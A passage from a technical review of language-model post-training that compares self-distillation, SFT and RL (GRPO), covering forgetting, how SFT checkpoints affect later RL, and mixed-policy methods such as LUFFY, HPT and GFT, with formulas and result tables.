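Shenfeld and colleagues found that when they taught a model new skills, self-distillation preserved its other abilities much better than SFT. Training on chemistry questions reduced the model's average score on six general tests from 65.5 to 53.4 with SFT, but only to 64.5 with self-distillation, which also taught the chemistry slightly better. They don't report how much the model forgot when it was trained on the disaster facts.

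*MIXSD* reports forgetting after factual training, and self-distillation did not reliably reduce it. Self-distillation caused less forgetting than SFT in the two larger models but more in Qwen3-1.7B, where the average score was 5.1 after self-distillation and 14.3 after SFT, although the model learned 99% of the facts with either method.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that self-distillation did worse than SFT in a 3-billion-parameter model, and suggest that models this small learn too little from a demonstration in the prompt. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-1.7B well, because before training it answered every question correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt among many others. Self-distillation moved its weights much further from where they started than SFT did, with a squared distance of about 1,750 compared with 85, even though the model wrote its own training text.

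Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, give a theoretical reason why on-policy text isn't enough. The student writes the text, but the teacher determines what the student should write next, and a teacher with one particular solution in its prompt tends to favour that solution. Let $B$ be the policy that the student learns by copying the teacher. Let $Q$ be the policy that succeeds equally often while staying as close as possible to the base model. Then

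$$\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,Q)\ge 0$$

Suppose the base model gives one correct answer three times as often as another, and the teacher's prompt contains the rarer one. If the student learns to give only that answer, the excess is $\log 4$, or about 1.4 nats. SFT on the same answer would move the model just as far, so the theorem is a reason to expect self-distillation to cause more forgetting than an ideal form of RL, but not more than SFT.

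Wang and colleagues tested this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher's extra information is a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO with fixed teacher weights learned faster than GRPO at first, scoring 56.4% on AIME after the mathematics stage compared with GRPO's 44.7%. After all four stages, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the 32.7% it had before any training, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below the original 48.9%. When the teacher's weights followed the student's quickly, the model collapsed during the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

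How quickly the teacher follows the student had a large effect in the first stage too. A fast-moving teacher can copy the student's mistakes and teach them back, while a fixed one becomes outdated. In mathematics, replacing the teacher every ten steps and keeping it fixed in between gave a better average than either. Wang and colleagues trained the models on skills, not new facts, and their main comparison didn't include SFT. Their results therefore show that self-distillation can cause more forgetting than RL, but give no direct evidence about the best way to inject knowledge.

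*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO's gains often failed to transfer. The original programming evaluation used the same problems for training and testing, but held back some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained three models on some of the problems and tested them on others. GRPO raised the models' scores on the new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a single science, SDPO lowered its average score on the other sciences and tool use by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point.

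They also examined a second method, OPSD, in which the teacher has a reference solution to a mathematics problem in its prompt. The solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities along the student's answer. Most of the reported improvement came from running the teacher, but not the student, in the model's thinking mode, which taught the student to reason at greater length. The solution's small effect is probably less of a problem for new facts, because an article that names an election's winner should greatly change the teacher's probabilities at the point where the student has to give the name.

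## How SFT models behave in later RL training

Most developers run RL after SFT, so RL starts from the model that SFT produces. SFT can make correct answers frequent enough for RL to reward, but it can also make a model's rollouts so similar that they all earn the same reward. The checkpoint that scores best after SFT therefore often doesn't produce the best model after RL.

### Two effects on GRPO groups

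Suppose three versions of a model attempt the same 100 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Under GRPO, each version learns only from problems where its eight rollouts include both right and wrong answers.

| Version | Chance of a correct answer | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Problems with a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.2% on every problem | 0.2% | 12% | 2 |
| After moderate SFT | 30% on every problem | 30% | 100% | 94 |
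| After long SFT | 99% on 35 problems, 1% on 65 | 35% | 66% | 8 |

Before SFT, the model's sampled answers are all wrong for almost every problem, so GRPO has little to learn from. After moderate SFT, 94 problems provide a learning signal. Long SFT produces the highest pass@1, but the model repeats itself, and only 8 problems provide a learning signal.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) showed the first effect in three small models, using artificial tasks that chain simple operations. Some checkpoints could perform every operation reliably but never produced a complete correct chain during training, and RL did not improve them. After a modest amount of SFT on complete chains, they could produce correct answers, and RL then improved them substantially.

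Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the second effect in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small open model, on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes, then applied the same RL to both checkpoints.

| SFT passes | Entropy after SFT | Points gained on MATH-500 from extra attempts | Average on five mathematics tests after SFT | Same average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.184 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 20.0 |
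| 32 | 0.024 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 17.5 |

The 32-pass model started RL one point ahead and finished 2.5 points behind. This is an extreme case, because SFT ran at a constant learning rate until the training loss was almost zero. Liu and colleagues also report a deficit on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Both models scored below chance on all three, however, so the difference may reflect only how they formatted their answers.

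The results of their second experiment, which used Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks, are less clear. Longer SFT lowered the success rate after RL from 78.3% to 70.3% on shop tasks, but raised it from 16.1% to 19.9% on airline tasks. Liu and colleagues describe both changes as losses.

### Better SFT scores and worse final models

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether a better SFT score leads to a better model after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. The starting models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. For SFT they used public mathematical reasoning datasets, and varied the number of examples, the number of passes over the data and the length of the solutions.

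Kang and colleagues then trained each fine-tuned model using GRPO, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They did at least four RL runs of up to five days for each training recipe and kept the best result. Scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, with 64 answers to each problem.

For Llama, a straight line fitted to the SFT scores explained 43% of the variation in scores after RL, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The SFT score therefore helps predict the score after RL, but not well enough to choose reliably between similar checkpoints.

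Repeated passes over the same data were one reason SFT scores failed to predict results after RL. Mistral's SFT score was still rising at four passes, but its result after RL stopped improving after two. Compared with two passes, eight gave a better SFT score but a visibly worse model after RL.

Some repetition helps, though. In most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Ren and colleagues found the same advantage for SFT alone. The benefit seems to run out after a few passes. In one comparison on MATH-500, Llama trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower after SFT than Llama trained on a smaller, repeated set, but 5.9% higher after RL.

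With Llama and Mistral, SFT on the shortest examples also raised scores faster than SFT on random ones, but the models were significantly worse after RL. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but teach less of the reasoning that RL can build on. SFT data close to the model's own output may therefore be poor preparation for RL, even though they help preserve old abilities.

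For Qwen3-4B-Base, more passes over the SFT data raised the score after SFT well above the base model's but lowered the score after RL. Adding new examples also raised the SFT score but left the final result unchanged. Only two sets clearly improved the final model. One contained the longest examples, and the other, which gave the best result, combined 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest. Several other sets left the final model significantly worse than one trained with RL alone.

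Qwen3 base models may gain little from the first effect. Huan and colleagues' RL run on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base succeeded without any SFT, so that model already produced enough correct answers to learn from. If the same is true of the 4-billion-parameter version, SFT could do little except make it narrower. The length limit may also have contributed, because Kang and colleagues capped SFT examples, rollouts and test answers at about 8,000 tokens, which penalises a model that has learned to write longer answers.

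Kang and colleagues cite a similar result for vision-language models. *SFT or RL?*, a 2025 study by Hardy Chen and colleagues, found that SFT on reasoning generalised poorly and that RL without SFT did better. The same explanation fits if those models could already earn rewards before SFT. The result doesn't justify skipping SFT when a model's success rate is close to zero.

### Predicting the result of RL

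Kang and colleagues propose two measurements that a developer can make before starting RL. One is pass@k with a large $k$. If a model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They used $n=256$ and $k=64$. A problem with one correct answer in 256 has a pass@64 of 25%, and a problem with four has 69%, although their pass@1 values are only 0.4% and 1.6%. Pass@64 therefore gives substantial credit for rare successes, which RL needs. In the invented example above, it ranks the moderate checkpoint ahead of the long one, while pass@1 reverses the order.

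The other measurement is validation loss, the SFT loss on examples held out of training. It rises when a model assigns too much probability to particular wordings. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the next token in a held-out solution, that token alone adds 6.9 to the loss.

To compare the predictors, Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of some models and used it to predict the others. The table gives the share of the variation in final scores that each predictor explained:

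| Comparison | Model | Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, different amounts of SFT | Llama | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| One dataset, different amounts of SFT | Mistral | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Different datasets, one pass | Llama | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Different datasets, one pass | Mistral | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Both alternative predictors beat pass@1, but each comparison included only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. For Mistral on one dataset, the results varied so much between random splits that it is uncertain which alternative is better. The test also left out Qwen3, the model for which SFT scores were most misleading, because its scores after RL were too close together.

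Kang and colleagues did not compare datasets by validation loss, because each dataset had its own held-out examples. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* by measuring every model's validation loss on the same 199 held-out solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Across their SFT datasets, the lowest validation loss had a correlation of −0.92 with the best score they estimated RL could reach from Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.2-3B, its correlation with the best score they observed was −0.96 across five datasets.

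### Choosing a checkpoint

Studies that started RL from several checkpoints of one model disagree about when SFT should stop. Ding and colleagues used up to 889,000 mathematical solutions. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to navigate between screens in simulated apps. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about invented people.

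| Study | Checkpoints compared | Best start for RL | Effect of further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI Exploration Lab* | 1 to 5 passes | 1 pass | Lower reward in RL |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | 2 and 32 passes | 2 passes | Lower score after RL |
| Cheng, Zhang and colleagues | 1, 8 and 16 passes | 8 passes | RL collapsed, as it also did after 1 pass |
| Ding and colleagues | Many, on several datasets | Usually where validation loss levelled off | Lower estimated ceiling after severe overfitting |
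| Cheng, Yin and colleagues | 1,000 to 4,000 steps | 3,000 steps | No change |

The evidence for stopping SFT very early is weaker than it looks. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, the model given one pass of SFT began RL with a lower reward, learned faster and levelled off at the highest reward. But the comparison uses reward during RL training, not accuracy on new tasks. One pass may also have been a lot of SFT for this task, because the finished SFT model scored 98.9% on routes like those in its training data.

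Ding and colleagues found that stopping early was a mistake. They fitted this curve to each RL run, here without a small offset:

$$P(x)=P_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{A-P_{\text{SFT}}}{1+(x/C)^{-B}}$$

$P_{\text{SFT}}$ is the score at the start of RL, $x$ is the compute spent on RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches as $x$ grows. At $x=C$, the score has risen by half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With Qwen2.5-7B and the full dataset, the estimated ceiling was 80.7 when RL started early and 84.0 when it started after ten times as much SFT.

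Those ceilings are extrapolations, but the scores that Ding and colleagues observed with Llama-3.2-3B show the same pattern. The best early checkpoint reached 65.5 after RL, and the best later one reached 70.4. Most of the gain came from SFT, which alone had brought the model to 67.7. Without SFT, RL raised the score only from 2.1 to 3.0.

More SFT also improved results outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, an early Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint scored 51.0 after RL. A checkpoint with 30 times as many SFT steps scored 57.0, about the same as before RL. The early checkpoint gained more from RL but still scored lower, so a large gain during RL isn't a sign of a good starting point.

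Ding and colleagues recommend starting RL when validation loss is within 2% of its minimum. On an easier set of 102,000 problems, starting slightly later, when the loss was between 2% and 10% above the minimum, gave the best result. Beyond 10%, the performance ceiling on that dataset fell rapidly.

### A condition that fits most of the results

These studies may disagree because some models gave both right and wrong answers to the problems used in RL and others did not. The number of passes can't explain the disagreement, because one pass over 889,000 solutions is far more training than one pass over a few thousand.

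This would explain why Cheng, Yin and colleagues saw no harm from heavy SFT. Their training loss fell from 0.05 at 3,000 steps to 0.0004 at 4,000, which means the model had nearly memorised the data. Its entropy on the test questions almost halved, from 0.129 to 0.071. But SFT had covered only two separate skills, recalling facts from the weights and reading facts in the prompt. RL used questions that combine the two, and after SFT the model answered roughly a quarter to a third of these correctly. If it had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, 94% of groups of eight answers would still contain both right and wrong ones.

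In an arithmetic experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, SFT ran for 20 passes over only 2,048 examples, yet the model trained on two solution methods still improved greatly in RL. After SFT, that model chose between the methods almost at random, so its rollouts varied.

Large and varied datasets should delay the point at which rollouts become uniform, and the results of Ding and colleagues are consistent with this. RL added an average of 7.3 points to the estimated ceiling of models trained on the full 889,000 solutions, but only 4.9 points for a set of 1,000 and 3.6 for a random set of 102,000. The set of 1,000 brought the model to 74.1 points with about 1% of the SFT compute that the full set needed to reach the same score, but the model then stopped improving.

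None of these studies counted the mixed groups at each checkpoint, so the explanation remains untested. Low entropy is often a warning sign, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. *SignalReasoner* (2026) found that the last SFT checkpoint of a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless-signal mathematics was a noticeably worse start for RL than an earlier one, and also attributes this to reduced entropy. But entropy measures variation in wording rather than the variation in reward that GRPO needs.

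The collapse that Cheng, Zhang and colleagues observed probably has other causes. After one pass, their model called the Python tool often but pointlessly, and they think RL amplified this habit. After 16 passes, its pass@1 was higher than after eight, but RL collapsed again. They trace this second collapse to the use of separate programs to generate the rollouts and compute the updates, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch was about five times as large after 16 passes as after eight.

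They suggest that the model had begun to copy noise from its teacher. Text returned by the tool also made the model more likely to write tokens with extremely low probabilities, which destabilise the updates. To address this, they chose the checkpoint by pass@k and answer length instead of training loss. But RL itself caused part of the problem, since training also collapsed with four updates per batch of rollouts and became stable with only one. With these changes, the final model scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with the tool.

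### Recovering what SFT lost

RL can partly reverse the damage that SFT does to performance on changed tasks. Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies by Jin and colleagues for this result, including *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, and add that it holds only within a suitable range of checkpoints.

Outside that range, RL can fail to repair a model, as it did with Chu and colleagues' overfitted navigation checkpoint. This may be because RL still used the original rule, under which compass directions such as "northwest" were correct, and so kept rewarding the habit that caused the failure.

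RL directly trains away a habit only if the habit lowers reward on the training problems. If SFT has damaged a model's Spanish, RL on mathematics in English gives it no reward for recovering. Any recovery would have to be a side effect, for instance because the model stops applying one answer format to every request. A developer who wants a particular ability back would do better to include prompts that test it in RL.

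### New solutions and more reliable old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL finds solutions that the SFT model could not produce, or only makes existing ones more frequent. Cheng, Yin and colleagues found that RL can do either, depending on what SFT had taught the model. One of their questions asks what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall who the partner is.

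They gave one model SFT on such combined questions and another SFT on the two component skills, then trained both with RL on combined questions. The percentages correct, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Test questions | SFT on combined questions, then RL | SFT on component skills, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar chains of relations | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| New chains of familiar relations | 67.5 | 66.3 |
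| Chains with a relation absent from all training questions | 31.5 | 48.8 |

Learning the components first helped greatly when a question contained an unfamiliar relation, such as "advisor", but made little difference otherwise. SFT without RL also gave part of this benefit. On the unfamiliar relations, SFT on a mixture of component and combined questions scored 43.3%, while component SFT followed by RL scored 50.9%.

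Cheng, Yin and colleagues then compared each model before and after RL, allowing up to 512 attempts per question. The model trained with SFT on combined questions caught up with its RL version within 32 attempts, so RL had only made existing solutions more reliable. The model trained with SFT on component skills was still well behind its RL version at 512 attempts, and they conclude that RL had created a new ability.

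"New" has to mean very rare here because, as Qu points out, sampling can't distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability. For example, a correct answer with a probability of 0.0005 has a 77% chance of never appearing in 512 attempts.

Qu's experiments also qualify the claim that component skills are the deciding factor. Models with all the necessary skills failed to improve when they never sampled a complete solution. The component-trained model in the biography experiment avoided this problem because it already answered many combined questions correctly before RL. Qu therefore recommends measuring, before RL, how often the model produces complete solutions and whether it can perform each step separately. A few demonstrations of the combination should help a model that can perform the steps but never combines them, while a model that can't perform the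 steps needs training on those first.

*GUI Exploration Lab* gives a more practical example of RL learning to combine pieces that SFT supplied. SFT taught the model where single clicks lead in every part of a simulated app, including the part reserved for testing, but it taught complete routes only in other parts. The icons had random names and positions, so the model had to learn from SFT where they led. RL made the model better at using this knowledge. After RL on routes outside the test part, accuracy on routes inside it rose from 41.8% to 52.3%.

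Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new solution methods appear during RL. Their forward-only model solved nearly all the short problems that suit working forwards and 60% to 65% of those that suit working backwards, and RL essentially did not improve its performance on the second type. When 90% of the RL problems suited working forwards, the two-method model used that method in about 90% of its answers, but its accuracy was still almost perfect on both types. A method can therefore become much more common during RL without the model losing its alternatives.

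### SFT designed to prepare for RL

If SFT makes rollouts too similar, changing its loss might help. Suppose a solution has 20 points where the model could reasonably continue in more than one way. If long SFT gives the demonstrated continuation a probability of 0.999 at each point, eight rollouts will all follow the demonstrated path about 85% of the time.

One remedy is to add a reward for entropy:

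$$L=-\log p_y-\lambda H$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the demonstrated token and $H$ is the entropy over all possible tokens. With two possible tokens and $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.90 instead of 1. At that probability, 88% of rollouts would leave the demonstrated path at least once. Liu and colleagues list several methods that add a term to preserve variety, including GEM and CurioSFT. Extra variety helps only if some alternatives lead to correct answers, and it adds mistakes at points where just one continuation is right.

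PEAR, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses importance weights to make SFT more suitable for later RL. The weights give more influence to demonstrations that the model might write itself, which directs SFT towards solutions that can appear in rollouts. This weighting could be a disadvantage when SFT is meant to introduce solutions that the model would never have sampled.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) mutes unlikely tokens, which might help later RL, but it also makes likely tokens even likelier, which reduces variety. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that RL after DFT reached 18.3, compared with 17.5 for the 32-pass SFT model and 20.0 for the 2-pass model. On the customer-service tasks, DFT followed by RL averaged 43.8%, below both the longer SFT (45.1%) and the moderate SFT (47.2%).

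Another option is to change the SFT data. Kang and colleagues cite work by Cen and colleagues, who wrote SFT examples that demonstrate exploration. Training on these examples lowered the score after SFT but improved the final model.

Liu and colleagues instead repair an overtrained model before RL begins. Their method, Rejuvenation, first averages its weights with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

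Setting $\alpha=0.5$ keeps half of every change SFT made. The method then finds the small set of neurons that contribute most to overconfident predictions and resets them to their base values.

The repair lowered the 32-pass model's mathematics average from 11.8 to 8.1, but after RL the repaired model scored 19.7, compared with 17.5 without the repair. Averaging the weights alone gave 19.3, so the more complicated second step added little in mathematics. Two passes of ordinary SFT followed by RL reached 20.0, so the repair is mainly useful to a developer who has only the overtrained checkpoint and the base model.

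## Objectives that combine SFT and RL, compared with running one after the other

A developer who runs SFT before RL has to decide when to stop SFT. Mixed-policy methods remove that decision by training on demonstrations and the model's own rollouts in the same run. In 2025, the developers of several such methods reported higher mathematics scores than SFT followed by RL achieved. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) later showed that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in several of those comparisons.

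### One formula for both gradients

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from an objective that rewards correct answers and penalises distance from the demonstrations:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from, and $\mu$ sets how much imitation counts. The gradient has two parts:

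$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mu\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the policy gradient of RL and the second is the SFT gradient. Lv and colleagues then write the updates of many training methods in one form:

$$\text{update}=\mathbf 1_{\text{stable}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\hat A\cdot\nabla\pi_\theta$$

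The mask $\mathbf 1_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 for tokens that clipping switches off and 1 for the rest. $\hat A$ is an advantage, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability that rescales the update. Particular choices give particular methods:

| Method | Training text | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\hat A$ | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | The current model's probability | 1 | None |
| GRPO | Rollouts | The probability under the model that wrote them | Reward compared with the group | Clipping |
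| LUFFY, on its demonstrations | Demonstrations | 1 | Reward compared with a group of rollouts and demonstrations | None |

For SFT, $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$ equals $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is the usual gradient. The same holds for GRPO on the first update after sampling, because the current model is still identical to the one that generated the rollouts.

LUFFY, a mixed-policy method, sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to 1 because nobody knows how likely the source was to write a given demonstration. This also shrinks the gradient for unlikely tokens, as DFT does, because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. LUFFY compensates by replacing the probability $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+\lambda)$, which has a steeper slope when $\pi$ is small. With $\lambda=0.1$, for illustration, the gradient with respect to the logit of a token of probability 0.01 is 0.082, compared with 0.0099 under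 DFT and 0.99 under SFT.

Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL optimise a common objective without intrinsic conflict. If every demonstration is correct, a model that copies the demonstrations exactly receives the full reward and has zero divergence from them. That model is optimal for any positive $\mu$, and also for SFT alone. The two terms agree on the training prompts, but their shared optimum is pure imitation, so any benefit of combining them must come from how training approaches that optimum.

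The SFT and RL terms conflict when the demonstration is wrong. If the model writes the wrong demonstration with probability $q$ and a right answer otherwise, the objective is $(1-q)+\mu\log q$, up to a constant, which is largest at $q=\mu$. With $\mu=0.1$, the model that maximises the objective still gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The common formula therefore describes a family of updates, but it isn't evidence that any one setting both adds new knowledge and generalises. DFT, which sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\hat A$ to 1, belongs to this family. It improved mathematics scores but lowered accuracy on factual questions.

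### How the main designs mix demonstrations and rollouts

The simplest design adds an SFT loss to an RL loss. *SRFT* introduces Supervised Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, which applies both losses in a single stage and uses entropy to set their weights. CHORD, as *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes it, treats SFT as an auxiliary loss within on-policy RL. It scales the whole SFT loss with one coefficient and also weights each token according to the model's uncertainty about it.

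LUFFY instead puts one demonstration into the GRPO group alongside seven rollouts. If all seven rollouts are wrong, the group's mean reward is 1/8, so the demonstration gets an advantage of +2.65 and each rollout gets −0.38. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from a group of failures. If all seven rollouts are right, every advantage is zero, so the model stops imitating the demonstration on questions it can already solve. According to Lv and colleagues, SRFT also compares each demonstration with the rollouts in this way, so a group of failures gives it an RL update as well as an SFT update.

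UFT and Prefix-RFT give the model the beginning of a demonstration (the prefix) and let it write the rest. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Starting from the question, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and less than 1% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. Given the first seven steps, it succeeds 12.5% of the time, and about 66% of groups contain a success. According to Jiang and colleagues, Prefix-RFT trains the prefix with the SFT loss and the model's continuation with RL. Users won't supply a prefix, so Prefix-RFT shortens it during training.

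Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which Lv and colleagues propose, chooses between the two losses separately for each question. The model writes eight answers, and a program calculates the share $P$ that are correct:

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P\le\gamma\\ L_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P>\gamma\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. If a Qwen model answers an easy question correctly in six of eight attempts, $P$ is 0.75, so HPT applies RL and ignores the demonstration. With the usual GRPO formula, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. When all eight attempts at a hard question fail, $P$ is 0, so HPT ignores the rollouts and runs SFT on the stored demonstration. If the model later solves that question once in eight attempts, HPT switches to RL. A Llama model with the same record would stay in SFT, because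 1/8 is below its threshold.

Chance also affects the choice. A Qwen model that solves a question on 25% of attempts still fails all eight attempts 10% of the times it sees the question, and HPT then treats the question as hard.

ReLIFT also uses SFT for hard questions, but in batches. During RL, it collects questions the model does badly on, together with correct worked solutions, and takes one SFT step once it has enough.

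The designs differ most clearly in what they do with each kind of group:

| Method | All rollouts wrong | Some right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No update | RL | No update |
| CHORD | SFT loss | SFT loss and RL | SFT loss |
| LUFFY | Imitation, and lower probability for the rollouts | Imitation and RL | No update |
| HPT with $\gamma=0$ | SFT | RL | No update |
| ReLIFT | Question saved for a later SFT step | RL | No update |

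Lv and colleagues tested variants of HPT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using six mathematics tests. HPT averaged 41.9. Replacing its SFT loss with LUFFY's method of learning from demonstrations lowered the average to 38.1, and a mixture of the two reached 40.3. Raising the threshold to 1/8 or 2/8, which sends more questions to SFT, gave 38.7 and 39.0. These results favour plain SFT, applied only to questions where none of the model's sampled answers is correct. But the results come from one small model, and Lv and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same tests they used to report HPT's performance.

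### Group Fine-Tuning

*GFT* proposes a single objective meant to combine efficient knowledge injection with robust generalisation. It starts from the interpretation of SFT as a policy gradient and derives two changes, a mixed group of answers and a limit on the influence of unlikely tokens.

Each group has eight answers to one mathematics problem. One is the dataset's own solution, three come from a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, and four come from the model being trained. A reward function scores all eight, and the GRPO formula turns the scores into advantages. If the four outside answers and one of the model's own are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. The model then learns from the five right answers and learns to avoid its own three wrong ones.

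The GFT paper describes building these groups as data preparation that takes far fewer resources than online RL. This suggests that the model's four answers stay fixed during training. If so, they become off-policy as the model changes. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a stored set of a model's own answers could still cause heavy forgetting.

The second change is a threshold $\tau$ on token probability, which worked best at about 0.7. For answer $k$ with advantage $A_k$, and token $t$ with probability $p_{k,t}$, the loss is

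$$L_{\text{GFT}}=-\sum_k A_k\sum_t C(p_{k,t})\log p_{k,t},\qquad C(p)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{sg}(p) & \text{if } p<\tau\\ 1 & \text{if } p\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient from DFT. The pull on a token's logit is therefore $A\,C(p)\,(1-p)$. With an advantage of 1:

| Probability of the token | Pull under SFT | Pull under DFT | Pull under GFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
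| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Below the threshold, GFT weights tokens exactly as DFT does, so a token with a probability of 0.01, such as an unfamiliar name, gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under SFT. The advantage can make up for some of this. If the fact is private and the larger model doesn't know it either, the dataset's answer might be the only right one in the group. Its advantage would then be 2.65 and the name's weight would be 0.026, which is still about 38 times smaller than under SFT.

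*GFT* also prints a gradient with an extra division by the token's probability. By that formula, the same token would keep its full SFT weight, but it isn't the derivative of the printed loss. The ablations also fit the loss better. In these experiments, the developers removed one component at a time from GFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Training | AMC23 | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 46.5 | 23.4 |
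| SFT (neither component) | 31.3 | 60.7 | 24.6 |
| Threshold only | 35.8 | 63.9 | 26.6 |
| Mixed group only | 42.8 | 66.0 | 27.8 |
| Both | 46.1 | 70.5 | 30.5 |

With only the threshold, the model scored 35.8 and 63.9 on the first two tests. DFT's scores were similar, at 36.4 and 64.4, as expected if the two weightings are nearly identical. The mixed group contributes more than the threshold, but training was less stable without the threshold.

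The developers then varied how many of the eight answers came from outside. On three tests, the model averaged 24.8 with eight outside answers, 43.6 with six, 43.1 with four, 45.6 with two and 30.8 with none. With eight, it scored about the same as before training. If nearly all the outside answers are correct, nearly all the advantages are zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Having both correct and incorrect answers in the group therefore matters more than the exact number from outside, and the standard setting of four scored lower than two or six.

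The main experiment trained GFT and GRPO on 10,000 problems from NuminaMath, with eight answers each, and the SFT-type methods on 100,000 problems with one answer each. Averaging the six mathematics tests in the main results gives:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | GRPO | GFT without the larger model's answers | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 54.9 |
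| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 37.3 | 41.4 | 40.4 |

GFT beats GRPO by about three to six points. Its lead over SFT is larger on most of these models, but that comparison is less fair, because GFT uses a reward and SFT doesn't. NuminaMath is also weak data for SFT, as Ren and colleagues found. The results are much closer for DeepSeekMath, where GFT leads DFT by only half a point and falls below SFT without the larger model's answers.

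*GFT* tests forgetting with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of simple word problems and the science and mathematics part of MMLU:

| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS (word problems) | 96.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 86.4 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 41.0 | 35.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |

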